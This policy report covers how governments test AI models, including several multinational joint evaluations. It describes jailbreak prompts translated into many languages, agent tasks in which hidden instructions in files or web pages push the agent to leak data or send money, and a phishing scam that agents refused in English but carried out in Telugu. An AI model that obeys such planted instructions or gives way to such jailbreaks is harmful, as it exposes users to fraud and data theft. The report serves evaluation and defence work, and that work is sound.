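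An agency reviewer who had no part in developing the system must then check the impact assessment for gaps. A named official has to sign to accept the risk, and the agency continues monitoring the system after deployment. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document all this, and they must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

Small, short pilots don't have to meet the requirements if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Intelligence agencies are exempt altogether.

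OMB provides for some sharing. A council of chief AI officers is supposed to develop common templates and technical resources, and each officer must ensure that the agency appropriately shares its custom-built AI code and the data used to test it. Agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses and summaries of their waivers. But OMB's list of required actions doesn't include sharing test results. An agency can use the inventory to find others that use AI for the same job, but it then has to ask them what they found.

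Agencies also apply the rules differently. OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI tools that help evaluate applicants probably fall outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The two positions are compatible if a person makes the decision. But if a tool ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the tool has in effect rejected the other 480. An agency that classifies this use as support can skip the testing required for high-impact AI.

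Some agencies have yet to set up basic oversight. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found the agency needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses. In April 2025, OMB had given the main federal agencies, including the SBA, 90 days to convene such a board.

### What became of the Action Plan's directions

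Under the Action Plan, NIST and the US centre were to publish guidelines that agencies could use to evaluate AI for their own missions, and the centre was to convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to share what they had learned about building evaluations. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly implemented 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the auditors couldn't verify the other 33 from public information. The audit's text discusses several testing recommendations but doesn't give a separate verdict on the guidelines or the meetings.

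| Direction in the plan | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Guidelines for agencies' own evaluations | Partly carried out: NIST has drafted general guides, and GSA and NIST have promised checklists for agencies |
| Meetings at least twice a year | Unclear: the audit's text doesn't mention them |
| Testbeds funded by Energy and the National Science Foundation | Partly carried out: the foundation has funded some, including in agriculture and transportation |
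| National security evaluations led by the US centre | Under way: the centre has published several |
| AI procurement toolbox run by GSA | In use, with limited evidence that it improves purchases |
| Talent exchange between agencies | Unclear: the audit's text doesn't mention it |

NIST's drafts on benchmarks and uplift studies are useful, but they are written for anyone who tests AI. A benefits office would still have to adapt them to test its own claims system. Offices like this are the least likely to have staff who can do that, so the checklists should help them most.

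The meetings may have happened without much publicity. If they haven't happened, holding them would be one of the easiest improvements to make, because they require no new law and little money.

### Why sharing breaks down

Classification is the most complete barrier to sharing. A classified finding can go only to people with the right clearance and an official need to know, and an agency's AI buyers often have neither. If the NSA found that a coding model tended to introduce a subtle security flaw, a civilian agency using the model would badly need that information. Officials can write an unclassified warning that leaves out how the testers found the problem, but this takes time, and a vague warning may be hard to act on.

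The NSA has had a leading role in the government's voluntary testing programme since the summer of 2026. Its deputy director didn't say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*), and many other details of the process are confidential (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*). A civilian buyer therefore can't tell from public sources whether a particular model has been through these tests.

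Nondisclosure terms can prevent agencies from sharing even unclassified results. The US centre's agreements with developers are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether they allow it to pass findings to GSA. Sharing findings would help government buyers, but developers might stop handing over unreleased models if they expected every bad result to reach such a major customer. A reasonable compromise would be to keep results from unfinished models within the testing team and share those that still apply to the version on sale.

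Agencies test for different purposes, so they can judge the same behaviour in opposite ways. If a model refuses most questions about pathogens, a security tester will probably be reassured, but a scientist at NIH will find the model useless. The two can share transcripts, but a single pass mark would not suit both.

Duplicated tests are harder to document because agencies publish little about their testing. The best evidence is indirect. According to the Wilson Center, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that four agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. GSA was one of the four, even though it is meant to help the others buy AI. An agency that doesn't record its lessons can't pass them on, so others are likely to repeat its work and mistakes.

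Agencies may not be using even the published results. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the US centre's evaluations in procurement or other decisions. It suggests this could be due to confusion within the AI industry about what benchmarks are good for. A simpler explanation is that the published evaluations it lists all cover Chinese models, which few federal buyers were likely to choose.

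Staff shortages make all of these problems worse. The US centre has lost staff, and in April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director, according to ABC News. The agencies that would use the centre's work are short of staff too. k4i's *Six Ways Federal Agencies Keep Getting AI Procurement Wrong* reports that officials from five agencies, including GSA and the Department of Defense, told GAO they had trouble getting access to experts. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called it "untenable" after cuts to keep a person checking the AI's work. An agency that can't spare people to oversee its existing systems probably can't spare many to test new ones.

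### One central body or many testers

The main argument for a central testing body is that there are few experts. If the US centre's small budget of $10 million a year were divided among two dozen agencies, each would get about $420,000. That might pay for two specialists, with little left for computing. A central team can also compare models on the same questions, and developers are more likely to trust one group of testers with an unreleased model than 24 groups.

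Small agencies would gain the most from sharing testing work. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, compares agencies' plans for following OMB's rules. The Department of Homeland Security had its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, while the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., was still developing its procedures. The smaller agency's decisions can affect whether someone goes back to prison, so the people it supervises need good testing at least as much as people who deal with larger agencies.

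Testing in many agencies draws on knowledge that the central team lacks. The central team can measure how often a model misreads a document, but a benefits office knows which misreading would cost a disabled claimant a month's income. Separate tests also make it less likely that a serious fault goes unnoticed. If three agencies test a model independently and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%, compared with 20% if they all rely on one central test of the same quality. Some duplication is therefore worth funding, as long as the agencies use different questions and any agency that finds a fault tells the others.

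When agencies rely on one central body, its failure can also affect all of them at once. When the US centre stopped publishing evaluations in 2026, the agencies that depended on them had no obvious alternative.

Langevin argues that agencies should assess different risks but can mostly follow the same procedures. On that view, a clinic and a police force should test for different harms but document them in the same way. The same reasoning supports dividing the testing between a central team and the agencies. The central team should test the properties a model has wherever people use it, such as its cyber capabilities or how easily a hidden instruction can hijack it, while each agency should test the finished system on its own cases.

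The GSA partnership and OMB's rules already come close to this arrangement on paper, but they lack a dependable way for agencies to share results. OMB could add a few lines to the annual inventory for each high-impact use, listing the version tested, the kind of cases, the method, the error rate and a contact. Agencies already have to document their testing, so this would add little work, and they could keep entries for sensitive systems within government.

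## What joint tests between countries have shown

Countries that share testing work face the same obstacles as agencies within one government, along with differences in language and law. The UK institute and the US centre have tested some models together since 2024. The international network has published three joint testing exercises, in which institutes from several countries tested the same models using an agreed method.

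The British and American institutes started by testing two models before deployment, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They looked at biology, cyber capabilities and software development, and published their findings in November and December 2024. Each institute mostly ran its own tests, so together they got a fuller picture of each model but learned little about whether two governments would get the same result from the same test. The network's exercises came closer to answering that question.

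| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual and cyber exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Four unnamed models |
| Tasks | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Harmful requests and hacking challenges | Fraud, data leaks and hacking challenges |
| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 |
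| Leads | United States, UK and Singapore | Singapore, Japan and UK | Singapore and UK |

### The pilot: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. The aim was to learn how to test together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The testers knew strong models already did very well on at least two of the benchmarks, but that didn't matter much for this purpose. The teams met weekly, recorded their settings, and used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

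One of the benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Even so, Singapore measured a score of 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the United States. The teams then shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and in the limits they had set on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, almost the same as the American one. A team working alone could easily have published the wrong figure, because 89.9% is a plausible score.

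The teams also disagreed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The score, called F1, combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The United States measured the model's score at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The British and American margins of error were under half a point, so chance doesn't explain the gap between those two scores. The American team let the model reason before answering and spent extra time tailoring the prompt, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions.

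Debugging can't resolve a difference like this, because none of the teams had made a mistake. If governments had agreed on a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in Washington and failed in London and Singapore. The network's answer was to report the spread of scores across prompting strategies, which suits researchers, but a regulator with a pass mark would have to settle on a strategy before testing. The teams also discussed registering their methods in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

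Only the US team ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so the test's design may have caused part of the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Harmful requests in ten languages

The next exercise used those native speakers. The institutes translated English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

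Singapore ran the prompts through both models in all ten languages and had a third model judge the answers. Institutes then read the answers in the languages they knew and marked each one acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own set-ups to see whether the computing environment affected the results.

Human reviewers rated 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, by no more than 10–15%. On privacy, though, the models' English scores were about 8 and 14 points below their best scores in another language. Jailbreaks were the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably.

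The automated judge disagreed with the human readers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest for Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). They disagreed most often when the model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man at a given address could be used for a DNA test. The model explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage, and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this because of the warning, but the human reader thought the answer encouraged the user to go ahead. A judge with this weakness will favour models that attach warnings to harmful answers, and adding more questions to the test will not correct this.

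Translation caused problems that no judge could fix. A Canadian team that assessed the Cantonese answers found that a prompt about copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't work as a test of misuse, because the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. That makes each test more realistic but harder to compare with the others, since a Canadian and a Japanese version might cover different things.

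More than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the models' answers rather than annotators' differing opinions, which suggests that the human marking was reasonably reliable. But the published results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few annotators.

The UK led a separate cyber strand, summarised in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The strand tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and on about 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The summary gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the language of the prompts affected the model's hacking ability. The participants saved time by agreeing on the prompts and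 on Inspect before the tests began, which avoided much of the reconciling needed in the pilot.

### Agents, fraud and hidden instructions

Testing agents in several languages is harder because the institutes have to translate the agents' tools as well as the questions. If a task names a person in Telugu script and the agent converts the name to English letters before searching, an exact search fails, and the agent looks incompetent or even safe. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on an exercise with participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK the strand on cyber.

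In the fraud and leakage strand, Singapore gave 156 tasks in each of nine languages to a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one. The languages were English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The agents used simulated tools, so a successful fraud harmed nobody. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger, which the agent was supposed to ignore. The remaining tasks were innocent but risky, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

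Human annotators passed the larger model on about 46% of tasks, averaged across the languages, and the smaller one on about 23%. The two models in the earlier exercise on conversations averaged about 85% and 74%. Those models and topics were different, so the lower scores here are only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots. Results also varied widely by type of task. In French, the larger model passed 92% of the leakage tasks with a hidden instruction but only 31% of those with a harmful request. Differences between languages also need caution because, with 156 tasks, a score of 46% is uncertain by about eight points either way.

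The pass rate is hard to interpret because it mixes safety with competence. An agent failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't work the tools, and around 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in such execution failures. Incompetence could also raise the score. The smaller model scored eight points higher in Farsi than in English on leakage tasks, and the Canadian annotators suspected that it couldn't follow the hidden instructions in Farsi. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. The Korean team recommended reporting refusals separately, which would make the results much easier to interpret.

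Some gaps between languages looked like failures of safety training. In one Kenyan task, the agent had to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a phone company, and get a customer to change a mobile-money PIN through a fake link. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu.

### Where the automated judges failed

The two automated judges in the agent exercise disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories. The judges sometimes misread the request itself. They classified a user's request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent, while human annotators recognised it as a crime. A judge's verdict could also vary with the language, as when one correctly failed an agent for carrying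 out a Kenyan payment scam in English but passed it for doing the same in Telugu.

The ranking of languages is less certain than it looks. Seah and colleagues give 41% as the highest disagreement rate for any language, but in their chapter on Mandarin they report rates of 45% on fraud and 65% on leakage for one judge. The chapter may include answers that the human annotators found impossible to assess, which the headline figures leave out. Seah and colleagues should have reconciled the two sets of figures, since the exercise was about method.

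An overall score can also hide large errors by a judge. The Japanese team compared human marks with one judge's marks for an agent working in English. Converted from percentages into numbers of tasks, the results are:

| Type of task | Passed by human annotators | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (93 tasks) | 46 | 61 |
| Innocent request with a hidden malicious instruction (38 tasks) | 25 | 10 |
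| Innocent but risky request (25 tasks) | 17 | 17 |
| All 156 tasks | 88 | 88 |

The judge was much too lenient on harmful requests and much too strict on hidden instructions. The errors cancelled out exactly, so someone who checked only the total would have concluded the judge was perfect. Testers who correct for a judge's errors therefore need separate error rates for each type of task, as well as for each model and language.

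### The cyber strand of the agent exercise

The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two more open-weight models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 hacking challenges. They started with a common set-up that gave each model ten attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results.

Most changes to the test setup had surprisingly little effect. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference, partly because the agents worked around a missing tool, for example by running Python from the command line. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and going from five attempts to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. In one set of runs, the better model solved about 68% of Intercode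 tasks and about 10% of Cybench tasks. If a government reports "hacking ability" from a single benchmark, the result therefore depends largely on which benchmark it chose.

These findings may not carry over to newer models. A model that gets stuck early gains nothing from a higher limit, but one that keeps making progress might gain a great deal. Seah and colleagues caution that a low limit could therefore understate what more capable models can do, and they recommend trying several limits on a comparable model first.

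One model did worse at higher temperatures. The report's detailed results and summary differ on which model it was. The report's advice to tune the temperature separately for each model holds either way.

Reading the transcripts revealed faults in the tests. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment, such as a missing file or a failed connection, in 13% of one model's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Most of the tasks were still solvable, but the scores probably understate what the models could do. Intercode had these faults even though it is a public benchmark that many people had already used, so secret government tests, which fewer people check, may well contain similar mistakes.

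### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Taking part in a joint test doesn't mean that a country could run the same test alone. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, offer a way to describe the difference. Their framework has four dimensions:

- Power: who controls the evaluation.
- Access: on what terms evaluators can use the models and computing, and for how long.
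- Adequacy: whether the test is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to inform.
- Independence: whether evaluators can choose what to test, run it, publish the results and continue without someone else's approval.

Adan and colleagues divide power into two parts. Design authority means deciding what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score them. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs. An institute that designs tests but depends on others to run them can't repeat a test when a new model comes out. An institute that only runs other people's tests may never examine the risks that matter most in its own country.

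Applying the framework to the ten member institutes in each of the three exercises gave 29 records, because the United States missed the agent exercise. The table groups the institutes by how many exercises they are known to have run models in.

| Ran models in | Institutes | Leadership and design |
|---|---|---|
| All three exercises | Singapore and the UK | Both led all three |
| Two exercises | Australia | Designed new parts of both, but led neither |
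| One exercise | United States and Japan | Each led one |
| One exercise | France, South Korea and the EU AI Office | France designed new parts of two exercises and South Korea of one; the EU AI Office has no recorded design role |
| None | Canada and Kenya | Kenya designed new parts of one exercise; Canada has no recorded design role |

The lead institutes ran the models in every exercise. Kenya first annotated Kiswahili answers and later wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Canada translated, annotated and analysed answers in several languages and helped analyse the cyber transcripts. There is no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model. Since Canada is rich and Kenya is not, national income alone can't explain how the work was divided.

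A country can take part in joint tests without having all the expertise in one government office. Australia drew on CSIRO's Data61, part of the national science agency, and four other organisations, including a university institute and a security company, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*.

The records have large gaps. The pilot report names only its three leads, so the role is unknown in seven of the 29 records. For the later exercises, "none recorded" means that the reports mention no model run, though an institute may have done unrecorded work. The documents also don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models but couldn't, or agreed to specialise in languages. Adan and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and plan to interview participants.

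They also point out that the judges in the agent exercise did worst in the languages of participants with the least control over the tests, though they don't claim that the lack of control caused the poor performance. The earlier exercise gives a reason to doubt that it did, because the judge there did worst in Japanese even though Japan co-led the exercise and ran its own tests, while the judge's disagreement rate for Kiswahili was no more than 5%. A shortage of training data in some languages, or the difficulty of particular tasks, could explain the pattern just as well.

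Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and computing, and lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring. This would cost more than having Singapore run everything, but it would also provide a second team running the same test, which the exercises have mostly lacked. In the pilot, a second team running the same test exposed the most useful error. For open-weight models, the main obstacles are computing and staff, because nobody needs the developer's permission. The prompts from the multilingual exercise are public, so a country repeating that test could start with them.

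### The American absence and the network's work since

The United States helped lead the pilot, contributed only comments on the cyber analysis to the next exercise, and took no part in the one on agents. Neither Seah and colleagues nor Adan and colleagues give a reason. The timing suggests a change in priorities, since the US centre received its new name and industry-focused mandate in June 2025, a month before the agent exercise. Fraud tests in nine languages were not closely related to the national security work that the centre kept. But the cyber strand was much closer to that work and used the centre's own version of Cybench, so a change in priorities may not fully explain the US withdrawal.

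The United States stayed in the network. Greenberg's *AI Security Institute Focuses on AI Measurements and Evaluations* lists it among the ten members at the time of the renaming. Members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The US centre has also continued to work directly with the UK institute, as in their joint assessment of Kimi K3.

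Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise published by October 2026. The network has concentrated on written guidance instead, with the UK as its coordinator for the year. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that the network's members announced agreement in February 2026 on principles including reproducibility and transparency. They left open what information testers should share and how to test whole systems rather than just models. Singapore's institute has since published a paper on testing systems. The guide that followed in July covers many of the problems in the earlier exercises, such as mismatched settings and poor logs.

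### Common methods without common results

Joint testing substantially improved methods in the group's first year. In the pilot, teams compared their settings as they went along and had to reconcile their results afterwards. By the agent exercise, the cyber teams started from a shared baseline and varied it on purpose. Working together also exposed faults that a single institute could have missed, including Singapore's low maths score and the judges' trouble with Telugu.

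The exercises have not produced a common standard. The network's guide is advisory, and an institute faces no consequence for ignoring it. Two members can still test the same model with different prompts and publish scores ten points apart, as happened in the pilot.

None of the exercises committed a government to accepting another's results. The network said nobody should read its multilingual and cyber tests as showing whether a system was "unsafe or appropriate for release". Before relying on a foreign result, a government would want evidence that the other institute gets the right answer on a known case. Members could provide that evidence fairly cheaply by repeating the pilot regularly, with all of them testing the same unchanged open-weight model. Some members would still need help with computing, and the tests would have to be harder than school maths.

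The network's exercises haven't included any model known to be unreleased. The named models were already public, and the models in the agent exercise weren't named, so outsiders can't repeat those tests or compare the results with others. Developers have good reason to hesitate before giving an unreleased model to ten governments, since each extra tester adds a risk of leaks. The 2024 tests of Claude and o1 involved only two governments, both of which already worked with the companies. A small group like that could test unreleased models and share its methods with the wider network, though the other members would have to accept its findings without checking them.

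## What makes a government's results credible to the public and to developers

Careful testing doesn't guarantee that anyone will believe a government's results. Both the public and developers may have doubts, since most people can't rerun the test and developers often know the model better than the testers do. Because their reasons differ, a rule that reassures one group can alarm the other.

### What each audience needs

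Someone who reads that a chatbot is safe will want to know whether the company or a minister influenced the finding. Few readers can check the analysis, so they have to judge the tester by who pays it, whether it discloses its methods, and whether it is free to publish results that embarrass its sponsors. The best evidence of that freedom is a record of publishing such results, which a new institute doesn't have.

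Developers worry more about incompetent testing. A tester who sets the wrong token limit can make a good model look weak, and the company may lose customers before anyone notices the error. Developers also want their rivals to face the same test, their secrets to be protected, and a chance to correct mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a group of leading developers, accepts that outside assessments can add expertise and methodological independence, but its report covers their use "where appropriate", which leaves companies a lot of discretion over when to use them.

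The requirements for credible results conflict in several ways. If a tester publishes its questions, outsiders can check them for errors, but developers can train their models on them. A developer who reads a draft report may catch a serious mistake, or may press the tester to soften a finding. People who used to work at AI laboratories know how to test a model properly, but readers may suspect them of going easy on former colleagues.

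### AEF-1 and the assurance levels

In 2025 Stosz and colleagues set out minimum conditions for outside evaluations in AEF-1, a standard developed jointly by members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator must at least be able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally should have access to its internals. The evaluator also needs enough time, enough computing power to explore unexpected results, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how the findings are presented.

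AEF-1 also covers conflicts of interest, open reporting and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk and helped write the standard, says it applies these rules by asking developers for model versions without safety filters or safety training, and by stating in its public report if its access was inadequate. It also says it accepts money from some companies to cover costs, discloses this, and never agrees to funding that depends on the results.

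AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator could meet every condition for one model and then lose access to the next. Adan and colleagues point out that the standard assumes the evaluator already has access. They ask instead whether the evaluator could keep that access on terms it sets itself.

AEF-1's rules on autonomy, as SecureBio describes them, guard against control by developers. A government tester could follow them while a minister chose which models to test and when to announce the results. A template from the Evaluation Cooperation Group, which brings together the evaluation offices of development banks, is more useful here because those offices know the problem from evaluating their own employers' projects. The template covers whether an office selects its own work programme, has a protected budget, and decides the design, scope and timing of its evaluations without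 interference from management.

Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would materially change their conclusions.

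Such a label would help readers, because "the government tested it" can mean a week of prompting or months spent with internal records. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to state their assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold, for example after a model update. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, which gives them a reason to favour more auditing. The levels also mainly measure how far an auditor depends on the company's word, and an agency with excellent access could in principle still be under heavy political control.

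### Who appoints and pays the tester

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines licensed private testers, which several American states have begun to introduce. The researchers work for evaluation organisations themselves, but much of their reasoning also applies to government testing.

When a company chooses and pays its own tester, the tester has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. To remove this incentive, Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a fund, and that an administrator independent of both the companies and the testers choose and pay the testers. Drug companies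 have paid fees towards the US regulator's reviews of their products since 1992, but they can't choose the reviewer.

An agency funded by fees may still hesitate to slow down the companies that pay them. Setting the fees by law would help, since a company couldn't cut its payment after a bad result. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, avoids depending on a single funder by taking money from both the US government and the motor industry, and it has one committee to oversee its research and another to review it. Voluntary funding offers weaker protection. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, but the board still depends on Meta to add more money to the trust.

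A publicly funded tester does not depend on developers for money, but politicians still have power over it. The commerce secretary gives the US centre its tasks, and in 2026 the government fired one director within days of hiring him. Some political control is legitimate, because voters should have a say in what a public body works on. Ministers could choose the broad subjects and set a budget for several years, while the tester chose which models to test and when to publish. A fixed term would help protect the director from political dismissal, but it would also make an incompetent director harder to remove.

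The new state laws deal with only part of this. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to be audited every year by people who are financially independent of them. California will let organisations become officially designated verifiers, but it won't require any developer to use one. A developer there that dislikes a strict verifier can choose a different one or go without.

### Writing the standard and applying it

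A body that tests models against its own standard has little reason to look for faults in that standard and may be tempted to adjust the pass mark after an awkward result. The *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a separate EU body that would publish standards, vet outside evaluators, and audit evaluations by both the AI Office and companies. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar the body that licenses testers from running tests itself.

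People who write testing standards but never test models soon lose touch with how testing works. NIST's draft guide on benchmarks is better because it draws on the US centre's experience with frontier models. It would be sensible for testers to supply evidence and drafts, and for someone else to approve the standard and hear complaints about how the testers apply it.

NIST's double role has done little harm so far because its guides are voluntary. The role would matter much more under a discussion draft that circulated in Congress in June 2026, which would have the US centre license private testers of frontier models. If the centre also kept testing models, it would be judging organisations that do the same work and whose results might contradict its own.

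### Recording the plan in advance

Suppose a tester compares two equally good models on 19 benchmarks. If each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a significant gap by luck, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one significant gap is about 62% (1 − 0.95^19). A tester who chooses which results to emphasise after seeing them can therefore often find a gap to report, even though the models are equally good. Readers who suspect political motives will assume the tester did this.

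Registering the plan before testing is the usual remedy. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, asks testers to document and justify any departure from the plan. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the plan state the question, the model version, the intended use, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion, and that the report separate the planned results from anything testers found while exploring.

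A new model may do something nobody planned for, and the protocols allow testers to report this if they label it as unplanned. Developers could use a plan published before the test to prepare for it, so an agency can keep the plan secret until the test is over and publish only a cryptographic hash of it. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. When the agency later releases the plan, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

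### The developer's right to reply

Showing a developer the findings before publication can prevent a bad mistake, because the developer may know that the testers used an outdated version or broke one of its tools. But the developer can also use this early access to negotiate over the wording, or to delay publication until its product is on sale.

SecureBio shows companies its reports so that they can identify confidential business information, but they can't remove an unfavourable result. Brundage and colleagues would also let companies correct factual errors, which seems the better rule, because a published error hurts the public as well as the company. A fixed deadline would limit delay, and once it passed, the tester would publish the report with the company's comments attached.

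Some disagreements will remain after this process. Kalkar and colleagues would let the company fix the problem and have the tester check the fix, or take a technical dispute to a second panel that had no part in the original test. They would keep anything still unresolved visible in the record. They would also accept "insufficient evidence" as a proper finding, so that a company couldn't avoid a bad result by withholding information.

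### Repeating the test

Having a second tester repeat a test protects against mistakes better than any assurance from the first tester. In the international network's pilot, other teams' results revealed an error in Singapore's maths score. Repeat tests also help developers, because they can correct a result that wrongly counted against a model.

Repeating every test would be expensive and would give more people access to unreleased models, but an agency doesn't need to repeat them all. Suppose 10 of an agency's 50 reports contain a serious error. If a second team reruns the tests for five reports chosen at random, and a rerun always reveals an error, the team has about a 69% chance of finding at least one faulty report. The agency would also have a reason to be careful with every report, since it wouldn't know in advance which ones the second team would pick. Kalkar and colleagues propose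 setting aside money for repeats and letting neither the funders nor the original testers veto them.

### What to publish and what to keep back

Kalkar and colleagues propose publishing test results in tiers. The company and the oversight body would get the full report, and a company that uses the model in its own product would get the findings relevant to that use. Standards bodies would receive anonymized results from many tests. The public would get a short statement of what the testers examined, what they found and how far the result applies.

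*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), instead makes maximum transparency the default, with enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. This is the better starting point for tests of everyday products, but tests involving pathogens or cyberattacks need tiered disclosure.

The risk with tiers is that embarrassing results will end up in the confidential ones. Someone other than the developer therefore has to decide what counts as sensitive, and the public statement should indicate what is missing. SecureBio has a useful rule of telling readers whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions.

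Developers can also withhold results before they reach any tier. When Scale AI announced its agreement with the US centre, it said that developers could test their models with Scale and choose whether to share the results with the government. This choice may encourage more companies to take part. But if ten companies tested their models and only the six with good results shared them, the government could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the industry.

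### Staff who come from the laboratories

Few people have the skills to test frontier models, and many of them have worked for developers or hope to. Kalkar and colleagues praise AEF-1's rule that people must step aside from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in it. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction.

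Long cooling-off periods would make hiring very difficult for a government that already pays far less than the laboratories. Excluding new recruits only from work on their former employer would hinder hiring much less. An agency that hires an engineer from OpenAI can have that person test Google's models for the first year or two. Someone else should review the work, because a former employee may be too hard on a competitor.

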